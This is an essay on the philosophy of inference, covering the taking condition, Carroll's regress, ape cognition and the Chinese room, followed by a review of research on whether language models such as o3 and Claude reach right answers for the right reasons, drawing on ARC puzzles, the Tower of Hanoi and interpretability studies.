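Gottlob Frege described inferring as making a judgment because we are aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian loosened this description because people also infer from false premises and from premises that don't support their conclusions. His *taking condition* says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it "because of that fact". Someone who believes that last night's rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet, but believes they are wet only because he can see a puddle, meets the first requirement but not the second, so he hasn't inferred it from the rain.

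The condition excludes associations, even those that depend on what the thoughts are about. Shea recounts Boghossian's example of a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he presumably doesn't regard his enjoyment as evidence that others are suffering.

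It also excludes beliefs that merely cause other beliefs. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone realises he is seeing Aline, drops his coffee, and comes to believe his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helps explain his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer the second from the first. The case resembles Davidson's climber, whose thought of letting go makes his hand open.

Excluding face-reading from reasoning is more contested. We judge other people's moods from tiny cues that we could not list, and some psychologists call this unconscious inference. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, argues that we should not. If I misread your expression, my mistake is much like falling for an optical illusion, but if I reason badly about you, you can call me hasty or biased. Valaris's explanation is that reasoning expresses our own view of what the evidence supports, whereas we cannot see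 how we read faces. This seems to me the best argument for the taking condition, since it explains why we hold people responsible for their inferences.

Denying the condition also leads to odd remarks, such as the man saying, "It rained, and if it rained the streets are wet, so the streets are wet, though nothing I've said supports that." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) compares this sort of oddity to Moore's paradox, the strangeness of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". But the paper treats the oddity as what a theory of inference has to explain, and rejects the taking condition as a test of such theories.

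The condition needs some adjustment in any case, because people often infer from things they don't believe, for example when they suppose something to show that it leads to absurdity. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, therefore speaks of *accepting* a premise, which includes accepting it for the sake of argument.

Someone can also take a conclusion to follow without understanding why it follows. The trainee at the lender takes heavy debt to support a refusal because he read it in the manual, but he has little idea why it does. Wright asks in a footnote whether someone in a similar position, who accepts some premises and accepts on another person's word that they support a conclusion, has inferred that conclusion, since he hasn't worked it out himself. If we say that he has, then reasoning doesn't require understanding, even if the taking condition is true.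 Otherwise, the relevant kind of taking must include some grasp of the connection, and the condition is more demanding than it looks.

### Carroll's regress

The best-known difficulty for the taking condition is much older than the condition. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to consider a short argument from Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

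- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant one more thing:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

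The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it down in his notebook. The Tortoise now has three premises, but it still hasn't accepted Z, and it points out that someone could accept all three without accepting that *they* lead to Z. So Achilles asks it to grant another:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

It grants D as well, and again does not move to Z. The next line in the notebook is:

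- (E) If A and B and C and D are true, Z must be true.

When Carroll's narrator returns some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise are still there. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

Achilles' mistake is to treat the step from the premises to the conclusion as a missing premise. C is true, and anyone who infers Z from A and B would probably agree to it, but agreeing to C is not the same as inferring Z. As Boghossian (2018) puts it, an argument is a set of propositions, whereas an inference is a movement of thought. However many propositions Achilles adds to the set, the Tortoise still has to infer Z. Similarly, a programmer can store the rule "from p, and if p then q, conclude q" in a file, but the machine will do nothing with it unless it is built to act on what the file contains. Adding a second file with instructions for using the first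 doesn't solve the problem, because the machine would have to be built to act on that file too.

This threatens the taking condition if taking is a *belief* that the premises support the conclusion. The man with the boots would need to believe that the rain and the conditional together support the conclusion that the streets are wet. That belief is the same as Carroll's C. If he needs it to get from his premises to his conclusion, it is hard to see why he doesn't need another belief to get from the premises together with that belief to the conclusion.

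In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) thinks it does not help to treat the belief that the premises support the conclusion as a background belief instead of a premise, or to replace it with an intuition, as Boghossian later did. If the thinker has to accept that the premises support the conclusion, and this acceptance has to justify the inference, then something must justify the acceptance too.

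Making the process unconscious does not stop the regress, because an unconscious system cannot complete an infinite series of steps either. Wright asks us to imagine an unconscious state that approves each inference. If its content is general, such as "moves of this kind are fine", the system has to infer that the present move is of this kind. If its content is specific to the present move, the system has to infer that content from something more general, because people can make endlessly many different inferences.

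### Ways out of the regress

To avoid the regress, John Broome treats taking as part of following a rule, and following a rule as a kind of disposition. On his account, as Valaris describes it, the man is disposed to believe that the streets are wet when he believes the premises, and doing so seems right to him. The man doesn't use the fact that it seems right as a premise, so the regress doesn't start.

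Valaris objects with a case in which a hypnotist makes you believe that you hear trumpets whenever you believe that it's raining. This isn't reasoning. The hypnotist then gives you a second, unconnected disposition, so that believing you hear trumpets also seems right to you. You now have both of Broome's ingredients, but you still aren't reasoning. Broome would reply that reasoning is open to correction, so you must be disposed to give up the step if it stops seeming right when you check it. But suppose you check your answer to a multiplication against a printed table and then drop it. Valaris says you do so because you reason that your answer can't be right if the table gives a different one. Checking is therefore itself a piece of reasoning, and Broome's explanation of reasoning is circular.

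This objection is serious if Broome wants to define reasoning in other terms. It is less serious if he only wants to stop the regress, because someone can be disposed to check a step without checking it, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking.

Valaris himself proposes that taking the premises to support the conclusion is the inference itself, rather than a separate state that comes before it. He thinks of believing something as ruling out the possibilities in which it is false. For example, Alma is playing poker with Beth and has the ace of hearts, so she has ruled out every possibility in which she doesn't hold that card. She hasn't yet wondered whether Beth has four aces. When she does, she sees that Beth can't have four aces while Alma holds one, and she rules that out too. In doing so, she recognises that her own card settles the matter and comes to believe that Beth doesn't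 have four aces. The recognition and the belief aren't separate steps, so no further premise is needed to connect them.

Alma thinks only about the cards, never about her beliefs or rules of logic, which seems truer to life than Broome's account. But Boghossian's condition requires the thinker to draw the conclusion *because* she takes it to follow, and a mental act can't cause itself. Valaris accepts that taking is no longer an input to a causal process, so his account satisfies the condition only if we read its "because" non-causally. He also relies on Alma's ability to tell which possibilities make a statement true, which he calls a cognitive skill and regards as part of understanding the statement. If a hypnotist made her discard every possibility in which Beth had four aces, she would end up with the same belief without having exercised that skill. So Valaris avoids the regress by giving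 a bigger role in reasoning to understanding, or at least to understanding what the premises and conclusion mean.

Wright concludes that we should drop the taking condition. At some level, any mind must pass from one state to another without a further state that approves the move, and he sees no good reason to deny that some of these moves are inferences. On his *Simple Proposal*, someone infers a conclusion from premises when they accept the premises, move to accept the conclusion, and do so for the reason that they accept the premises.

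Wright supports this with a comparison to action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain why going was rational. We don't have to add that she recognized them as a good reason, or that she accepted a rule about acting on her desires. If she regularly failed to do what her beliefs and desires made sensible, we would doubt that she had them. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Similarly, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, believes his friend wouldn't hide where he had left it, and runs off to look elsewhere. According to Wright, nothing in the boy has to represent the rule of logic that his thinking conforms to.

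The comparison works less well for bad reasoning, as Wright admits. Some people reason that if it rained the streets are wet, that it didn't rain, and that the streets are therefore dry, forgetting that a street-cleaning lorry could have wet them. We can't say that someone must tend to make this mistake to have those beliefs. Yet it is still an inference, and Wright has no account of what makes the premises this person's reasons. He says we would have one if we knew what it is to act for one reason and not another, a problem Davidson gave up on.

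Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the condition. He argues that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, not that it is incoherent. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a much weaker version. They count it as implicit taking when rules built into a system's architecture guide its transitions between sentence-like representations. Explicit taking also requires the thinker to be disposed to endorse the transition. A computer might well manage the implicit kind. But this weaker condition doesn't mark the difference that mattered to Valaris, between what we do and what merely goes on inside us.

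### Whether a chimpanzee can take a conclusion to follow

Melis wants to keep the taking condition in a form that animals and small children could satisfy. His main example is the *two-cup task*, which Josep Call gave to great apes in 2004. The experimenter shows an ape two empty cups, then hides food in one of them behind a screen so that the ape can't see which. He removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Many apes then go straight to the other cup. This looks like an inference from "it's in this cup or that one" and "it isn't in this one" to "it's in that one". When Engelmann and colleagues repeated the task in 2023, 14 of their 16 chimpanzees did well above chance, and the group chose correctly in 95% of trials.

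But the apes could succeed without that inference. Susan Carey and colleagues suggest that they may look in the only place left without being certain that the food is there. Engelmann and colleagues therefore tried a harder task with three cups. They hid one piece of apple behind a barrier that covered a single cup, and another behind a barrier that covered a pair. The single cup had to contain apple, while each cup in the pair had a 50% chance. The chimpanzees chose the single cup 51% of the time, which gave the researchers reason to doubt that chimpanzees solve the two-cup task by logic.

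Melis thinks this conclusion is too quick. In the two-cup task the ape can eliminate a cup, but in the three-cup task any of the cups might contain food, so the ape has to compare a certainty with two even chances. Other experiments suggest that apes find such comparisons difficult. Similarly, people who do badly on a university logic quiz may still be able to make simple deductions. This objection seems fair, but it only removes an argument against deduction in apes. As Melis acknowledges, the two-cup task can't establish by itself that apes can make deductions.

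Even if the apes aren't using deduction, Melis thinks that they are responding to evidence and that this involves an *unreflective* kind of taking. He describes this taking both from the outside and from the animal's point of view. From the outside, we look for a disposition to draw the conclusion only when the premises reasonably support it, and to give it up after losing a premise. Suppose Sam, a football fan who hates Real Madrid, infers from Barcelona's win that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so the premise supports the conclusion. But Sam would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any premise, and so lacks the disposition.

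Melis suggests that an animal experiences taking as a feeling that the step is right. Some evidence for such feelings comes from experiments in which people and animals judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a delay, and a third option lets them skip the trial. They tend to skip the borderline patterns, apparently because they feel unsure. If inferences come with similar feelings, a strong feeling might lead the thinker to draw the conclusion, and a weak one might keep her from drawing it. Such a feeling isn't the acceptance of a proposition, so it can't become another premise in Carroll's regress.

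The dot task tests perception, so extending the idea to inference is a conjecture, and Melis presents it as one. A feeling can also be a poor guide to whether a conclusion is supported. In studies by Valerie Thompson and colleagues, people's feelings of rightness depended more on whether a conclusion was plausible than on whether it followed from the premises. Melis replies that such feelings need only be roughly reliable in easy cases and can improve with practice. If he is right, an ape can take a conclusion to follow without having any idea why it does.

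### The Chinese room

All of these accounts assume that the reasoner has thoughts about something, such as rain, cards or food. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle described a system that seems to draw correct conclusions without any such thoughts. His targets were programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people infer that he did not, and a program with some stored information about restaurants could give the same answer.

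Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rulebook to choose which ones to pass back, going by their shapes alone. Unknown to him, the characters he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has carried out every step of the program in the rulebook, but he doesn't understand the stories, the questions or his own answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

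According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the boxes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

Searle's critics deny that this follows. A man who has memorised the rules may have two largely separate sets of processes in him, one for English and one for Chinese, and the English set may be unable to report on the other. Searle was right that the only reason to credit the Chinese set with understanding was that it produced good answers, and that whether good answers are enough was the question at issue. But his own ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether the whole system understands it, since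 his critics never claimed that *he* would. The example does show that someone can carry out every step of a process without grasping what the process is about.

The man in Searle's room does reason, and even satisfies the taking condition, because he takes the rulebook's instructions and the shapes in front of him to support passing back certain other shapes. But he is reasoning about shapes, and does not infer from the burnt hamburger that the customer left it uneaten. Valaris complains that philosophers who treat reasoning as rule-following make it a matter of handling representations, when a reasoner's attention is normally on the world. Searle's room is an extreme case of what Valaris complains about.

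### Block's lookup table

The program in the room might do some complicated work, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that does almost none. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would converse as well as its programmers.

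We can work out how big such a table would be for a language model. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives prompts exactly 20 tokens long, or about 15 English words. There are 50,000 possibilities for each of the 20 positions, so the number of prompts is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. A table with an answer for every prompt needs that many entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about a hundred trillion of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, of course. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10²⁰ entries would be enough. But then prompts of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph, would need 10¹⁰⁰.

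So no real system could answer well across this whole range by storing the answers. It would need a much smaller mechanism that exploits patterns in the questions. That mechanism might not understand anything, since the patterns could be superficial. A particular system that does well in tests might still be looking up answers, because nobody can test it on more than a tiny fraction of 10⁹⁴ prompts, and it may have memorised answers to the common ones. To find out whether it has, researchers have to use unfamiliar questions or examine the system's internal workings.

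Block's argument only requires that such a table be conceivable, so the table's size doesn't refute him either. He was attacking the idea that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, which implies that the table would be intelligent. The example doesn't undermine the view that sensible responses are good *evidence* of intelligence, because nothing in our universe could converse for an hour by using such a table.

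Block thought that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. When you talk to someone over a two-way radio, sensible replies come out of the radio, but you don't think the radio is intelligent. The lookup table is similar, except that its programmers did the thinking in advance. If it correctly answers a question about an applicant's debts, one of the programmers has already reasoned about those debts, and the machine only retrieves the result.

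Two children may both be able to give all 144 answers in the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12, one from memory and the other by working them out. We can tell them apart by asking for 13 × 17. We can't test Block's table this way, because it already has an entry for every case within its limits. Judged by its behavior, it would also pass Melis's test. If we withdrew a premise, the machine would withdraw the conclusion, because its programmers would have written an entry for that too. The table is therefore a good reason not to treat dispositions to revise conclusions as the whole of reasoning, though they are useful for testing chimpanzees, which can't be consulting a table of this kind.

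### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that some machines already reason without understanding. Their examples are *reasoning models*, language models with extra training in working through problems step by step. Developers first train such a model to imitate worked solutions, then reward it for steps that people prefer or for answers that a program can verify. The trained model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and corrects some of its own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie call this simulated reasoning and count it as real reasoning, because they take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity". They say this ability can be purely behavioural, and that understanding is useful but optional.

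They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a model without common sense can make mistakes that hardly any person would. But they think critics should compare the models with ordinary people, not with Newton. Most people often get by with shortcuts whose principles they have never grasped, and children learn to reason largely by imitating others. Such reasoning is close to what Dennett calls competence without comprehension.

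Most people who can do long division have no idea why it works, and it would be absurd to say that they aren't reasoning. So reasoning doesn't require understanding why one's method works. But someone doing long division does take each line to follow from the one before, given the method, and will go back if she spots a slip. The example therefore gives us no reason to drop the taking condition, which says that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion.

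Reasoning is also probably not purely behavioural. If it were, Block's table would reason, even when it prints "wait, that can't be right" halfway through a solution because a programmer put those words there. Kempt and Lavie could sensibly reply that the table relies on its programmers' intellectual capacity rather than its own, but this reply appeals to how the answers were produced, not just to behaviour. They already say a good deal about process, for instance that a model uses the text it has already written to get further with a problem.

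If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, simulated reasoning fails the taking condition, since Kempt and Lavie deny that models have mental states in any demanding sense. They might say that Carroll has already discredited this version of the condition, but the alternatives don't help them much. Valaris requires the reasoner to understand the statements involved. Wright drops the taking condition, but he still requires the reasoner to *accept* the premises, and to accept the conclusion for that reason. The boy playing hide-and-seek needs beliefs about the bicycle, even though he needs no concept of a reason. Kempt and Lavie would do better to weaken their denial that models have mental states. A model with states that worked enough like beliefs could reason in Wright's sense without grasping why its conclusions followed.

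We can test Melis's version. Suppose a reasoning model refuses an applicant because of her debts, and we tell it what the trainee overlooked, that her repayments fall with her income. A model that takes her debts to support the refusal should reconsider, but not if we tell it only that she has changed her bank. Passing this test would be better evidence of taking in a language model than in Block's table, because the model has no list of every possible applicant to consult. Greater reliability alone would not be enough, since a model could refuse the right people every time and still reach its verdict whatever the premises were, like Sam with Real Madrid.

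## Do language models reach right answers for the right reasons?

"Which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" is a trick question, because both weigh a kilogram. A language model might answer correctly because it has compared the weights, or because questions that mention kilograms and feathers nearly always have that answer. We can test which by changing the question to compare one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers. A model that compares the weights will answer that the feathers are heavier, while one that relies on the familiar wording will still answer that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations like this.

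A system is right for the right reason if its answer depends on the features that make the answer correct. To test this, we change one of those features, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes as it should. We also change features that don't matter, such as swapping feathers for wool in a question about weight, and see whether the answer stays the same. We need both checks, because a model that always answered "they weigh the same" would pass the second.

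Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a mathematical version of the second check. Write κ(· | x) for the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible continuations of a text x, and let t be any change to the text that preserves its logic. The model passes if, for every such t,

TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

where ε is small and TV, the total variation distance, is the most by which the change raises or lowers the probability of any set of continuations. If a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and rewording the question lowers "yes" from 90% to 70%, the distance is 0.2. Højer also asks that when a conclusion follows from x by a rule of logic, the model gives it a probability close to 1.

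Højer doubts that a model passing such a test would be reasoning, because it would only be reproducing regularities in its training data. But how a model learned to answer doesn't determine what its answers now depend on. Children also learn arithmetic from examples, and we can still ask whether a child's answers depend on the numbers.

A system can even get logic right for the wrong reason. A model should complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a mechanism that other researchers found in a model completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It picks out the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other. A similar mechanism would complete the syllogism correctly, because C is the only letter not repeated. But it would also produce "C" after "All A are B. All C are B.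 Therefore, all A are", where C does not follow.

Chan and his co-authors are discussing *base models*, which developers train only to continue text. They add that a base model that gives a wrong answer may be continuing a worked example of a mistake, like those in textbooks, rather than attempting the right answer and failing. The test is therefore fairer to models that developers have also trained to answer questions.

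### Shortcuts in abstract puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles for testing abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 simpler puzzles of this kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

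Researchers gave the puzzles to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. They asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often and return the second smallest of them. This gave the right answer, but the digits are only labels, and the same rule could have given a different answer if the researchers had numbered the colours differently.

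With a medium reasoning budget and access to programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, while people in an earlier study solved 73%. But about 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if given digits. Beger and his co-authors also couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19% of people's correct answers. They found that the models' stated rules matched their grids in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is reassuring, but a model could still have found the answer another way.

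In a second experiment, which doesn't rely on stated rules, the team replaced each digit in the original ARC puzzles with a symbol (0 became "!" and 1 became "?") and gave the puzzles to a later model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On a harder successor set, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Nothing relevant to the puzzles had changed, so GPT-5.2 fails the test on a good share of them. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made the model depend on the usual digits. Accuracy might also have dropped because grids of punctuation are harder to read, which would be a different weakness. Still, most of the answers GPT-5.2 got right with digits must have stayed right with symbols.

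Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the puzzles came as images, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. It had often found the rule but failed to apply it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether a model that solves a puzzle once can apply the same rule to a new grid. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It got 63% of the grids right overall. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, since 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. So it seems to have mastered some rules and grasped many others only partially or unreliably.

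A correct grid is also only one sign that a model has grasped a rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) test a model's competence with each rule in five ways, because failures in related tasks can reveal gaps that accuracy alone would hide.

### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) varied the size of four puzzles while keeping their rules fixed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens.

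Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 5 disks, but its accuracy fell to almost zero with about 8 or more. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed beyond some puzzle size, and near that point they began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

Claude also did much better on some puzzles than others. In a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, it made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. In River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom, it failed with three pairs, though that version takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. If so, success depended partly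 on familiarity with the puzzle, which has no bearing on whether a move is legal.

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply published within days, that the experiments were at fault. He credits Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, with most of the writing. His clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. This was an error, but it doesn't explain why the models failed with three pairs, a case that does have a solution.

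Lawsen's second objection is about the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But a list for 8 disks takes only about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the models reach the limit. He thinks they cut their answers short, and quotes one model's statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

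A steady rate of small slips over a long list of moves can't account for accuracy close to zero. If Claude finished 95% of the 5-disk puzzles and was just as accurate on each move with 8 disks, it would still finish about two thirds of the 8-disk puzzles, since 0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66. Stopping early or losing track of the procedure could explain the near-zero accuracy.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out, and they may have recalled the program because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. People who know long division also make mistakes on 50-digit numbers, so failing at a large size isn't in itself evidence of a shortcut, and the contrast between the puzzles is better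 evidence.

The models in the Apple study are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were "wrong", that they came from a quirk in how developers trained earlier models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, gives no figures to support this, and Bubeck works for the company whose models he is defending. He may well be right that newer models can solve these puzzles, but the Apple study drew attention to the puzzles as tests of reasoning models, so success could also come from familiarity. A better test would use new puzzles and vary their size and wording.

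### What a new proof shows

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one shot.

The model can't have found the whole proof in its training data, because nobody had written one. It is also very unlikely to have produced the proof by luck. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a correct 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. A company could run that many attempts and use a program such as Lean, which checks formal proofs automatically, to find the one that worked. When asked whether the proof had relied on anything like this, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would, and that people don't use Lean to reason. If the model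 did succeed in one attempt, its steps must have been very reliable, even though it had no known solution to follow.

That is strong evidence against simple lookup, but it doesn't show how the model found the steps. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his view, a model combines pieces of the huge number of worked examples it has taken in to produce something plausible, which a person or program can then check. New theorems can come from new combinations of familiar moves, and human mathematicians find some of theirs this way too. So the proof doesn't refute Kambhampati, though as models solve harder problems, the word "approximate" has to cover larger departures from retrieval.

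OpenAI has published only a summary of the model's chain of thought, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model. Even the full text might not show whether the model reached its answer for the right reasons, since researchers disagree about how much such text contributes to the answer.

None of this matters much for the theorem itself, because a proof sets out the reasons for its conclusion and mathematicians can check each step without knowing where it came from. But a lender's decision about an applicant comes with no such proof. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the Santa Fe study, told Quanta that we want "the right answer for the right reason" so that we can trust these systems, including when nobody can easily verify their output.

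### The state between the city and its capital

Researchers can also investigate what an answer depends on by looking at the computation inside the model. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produce similar internal activity in Qwen3.5-27B, even when the puzzles look different. They say this is only a correlation, since they didn't alter that activity to see whether the answers changed.

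Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made such a change in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could instead have learned a direct link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" from texts that mention all three.

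The researchers first broke the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable. They found features for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. They then traced how these features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

The researchers then swapped the middle step. They left "Dallas" in the prompt but suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California instead. The model answered "Sacramento". When they put in features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the state would not have produced the capital of the new one. The answer therefore depends on which state the model represents, and "Austin" is correct because that state is Texas.

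But the team also found a weaker path that bypassed Texas and ran directly from Dallas to Austin, and both paths contributed to the answer. The researchers also estimated that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Addition on a clock face

Researchers can describe some much smaller networks in more detail. Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained one to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, much as a clock starts again after 12. The training data included about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

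At first the network memorised the sums it was trained on and failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was discovered when someone went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Nanda's team examined the network's internal workings and found that it was adding by rotation.

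The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is a 30° turn, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. To add them, we turn by both angles, for a total of 450°. That is one full circle plus 90°, so the hand points to 3, which is the correct sum on a clock.

The network doesn't store angles. It stores each number as a position on a circle, given by a cosine and a sine:

- 8 becomes (cos 240°, sin 240°) ≈ (−0.50, −0.87)
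- 7 becomes (cos 210°, sin 210°) ≈ (−0.87, −0.50)

It then combines the two positions using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b ≈ 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b ≈ 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The position (0, 1) is at 90°, or 3 o'clock. Finally, the network scores every answer c by how close it is to that position, using cos(a + b − c). The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock, so the network answers 3.

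With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score. The network avoids this by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. A wrong answer may be close to the right position on one circle but will be further off on others, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

When Nanda's team removed the parts of the network's activity that corresponded to these circles, the network could no longer add. When they removed nearly everything else, it did at least as well as before. This shows that the network uses the circles to add. The mechanism also explains why the network can correctly answer sums that weren't in its training data, which it couldn't do from a list of memorised answers.

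### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding in language models into three levels. They think understanding means seeing how things are connected, and each level involves a different kind of connection.

The first is *conceptual understanding*, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Evidence for a concept has to show that the feature responds to the bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures, and that nothing else activates it as strongly, since otherwise it might stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The feature also has to influence what the model does. When Templeton's team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its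 physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

At the second level, *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks how things change. Evidence has to show that the model represents the fact and that its answers follow from the representation. The Dallas experiment provides some evidence, because changing the model's representation of the US state changed the capital it named. The Othello experiment does too, because when researchers altered the model's internal record of the board, its moves changed to match.

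At the third level, *principled understanding*, a model has learned a rule that ties many facts together, instead of memorising them one by one. To establish this, researchers have to identify the compact mechanism that applies the rule and show that it produces the right answers in cases the model hasn't seen. The clock-face network meets this standard for addition on a clock with 113 hours. But it can't subtract, count or add on a clock of another size, so it understands very little about numbers. A principled mechanism in a large language model could be just as narrow.

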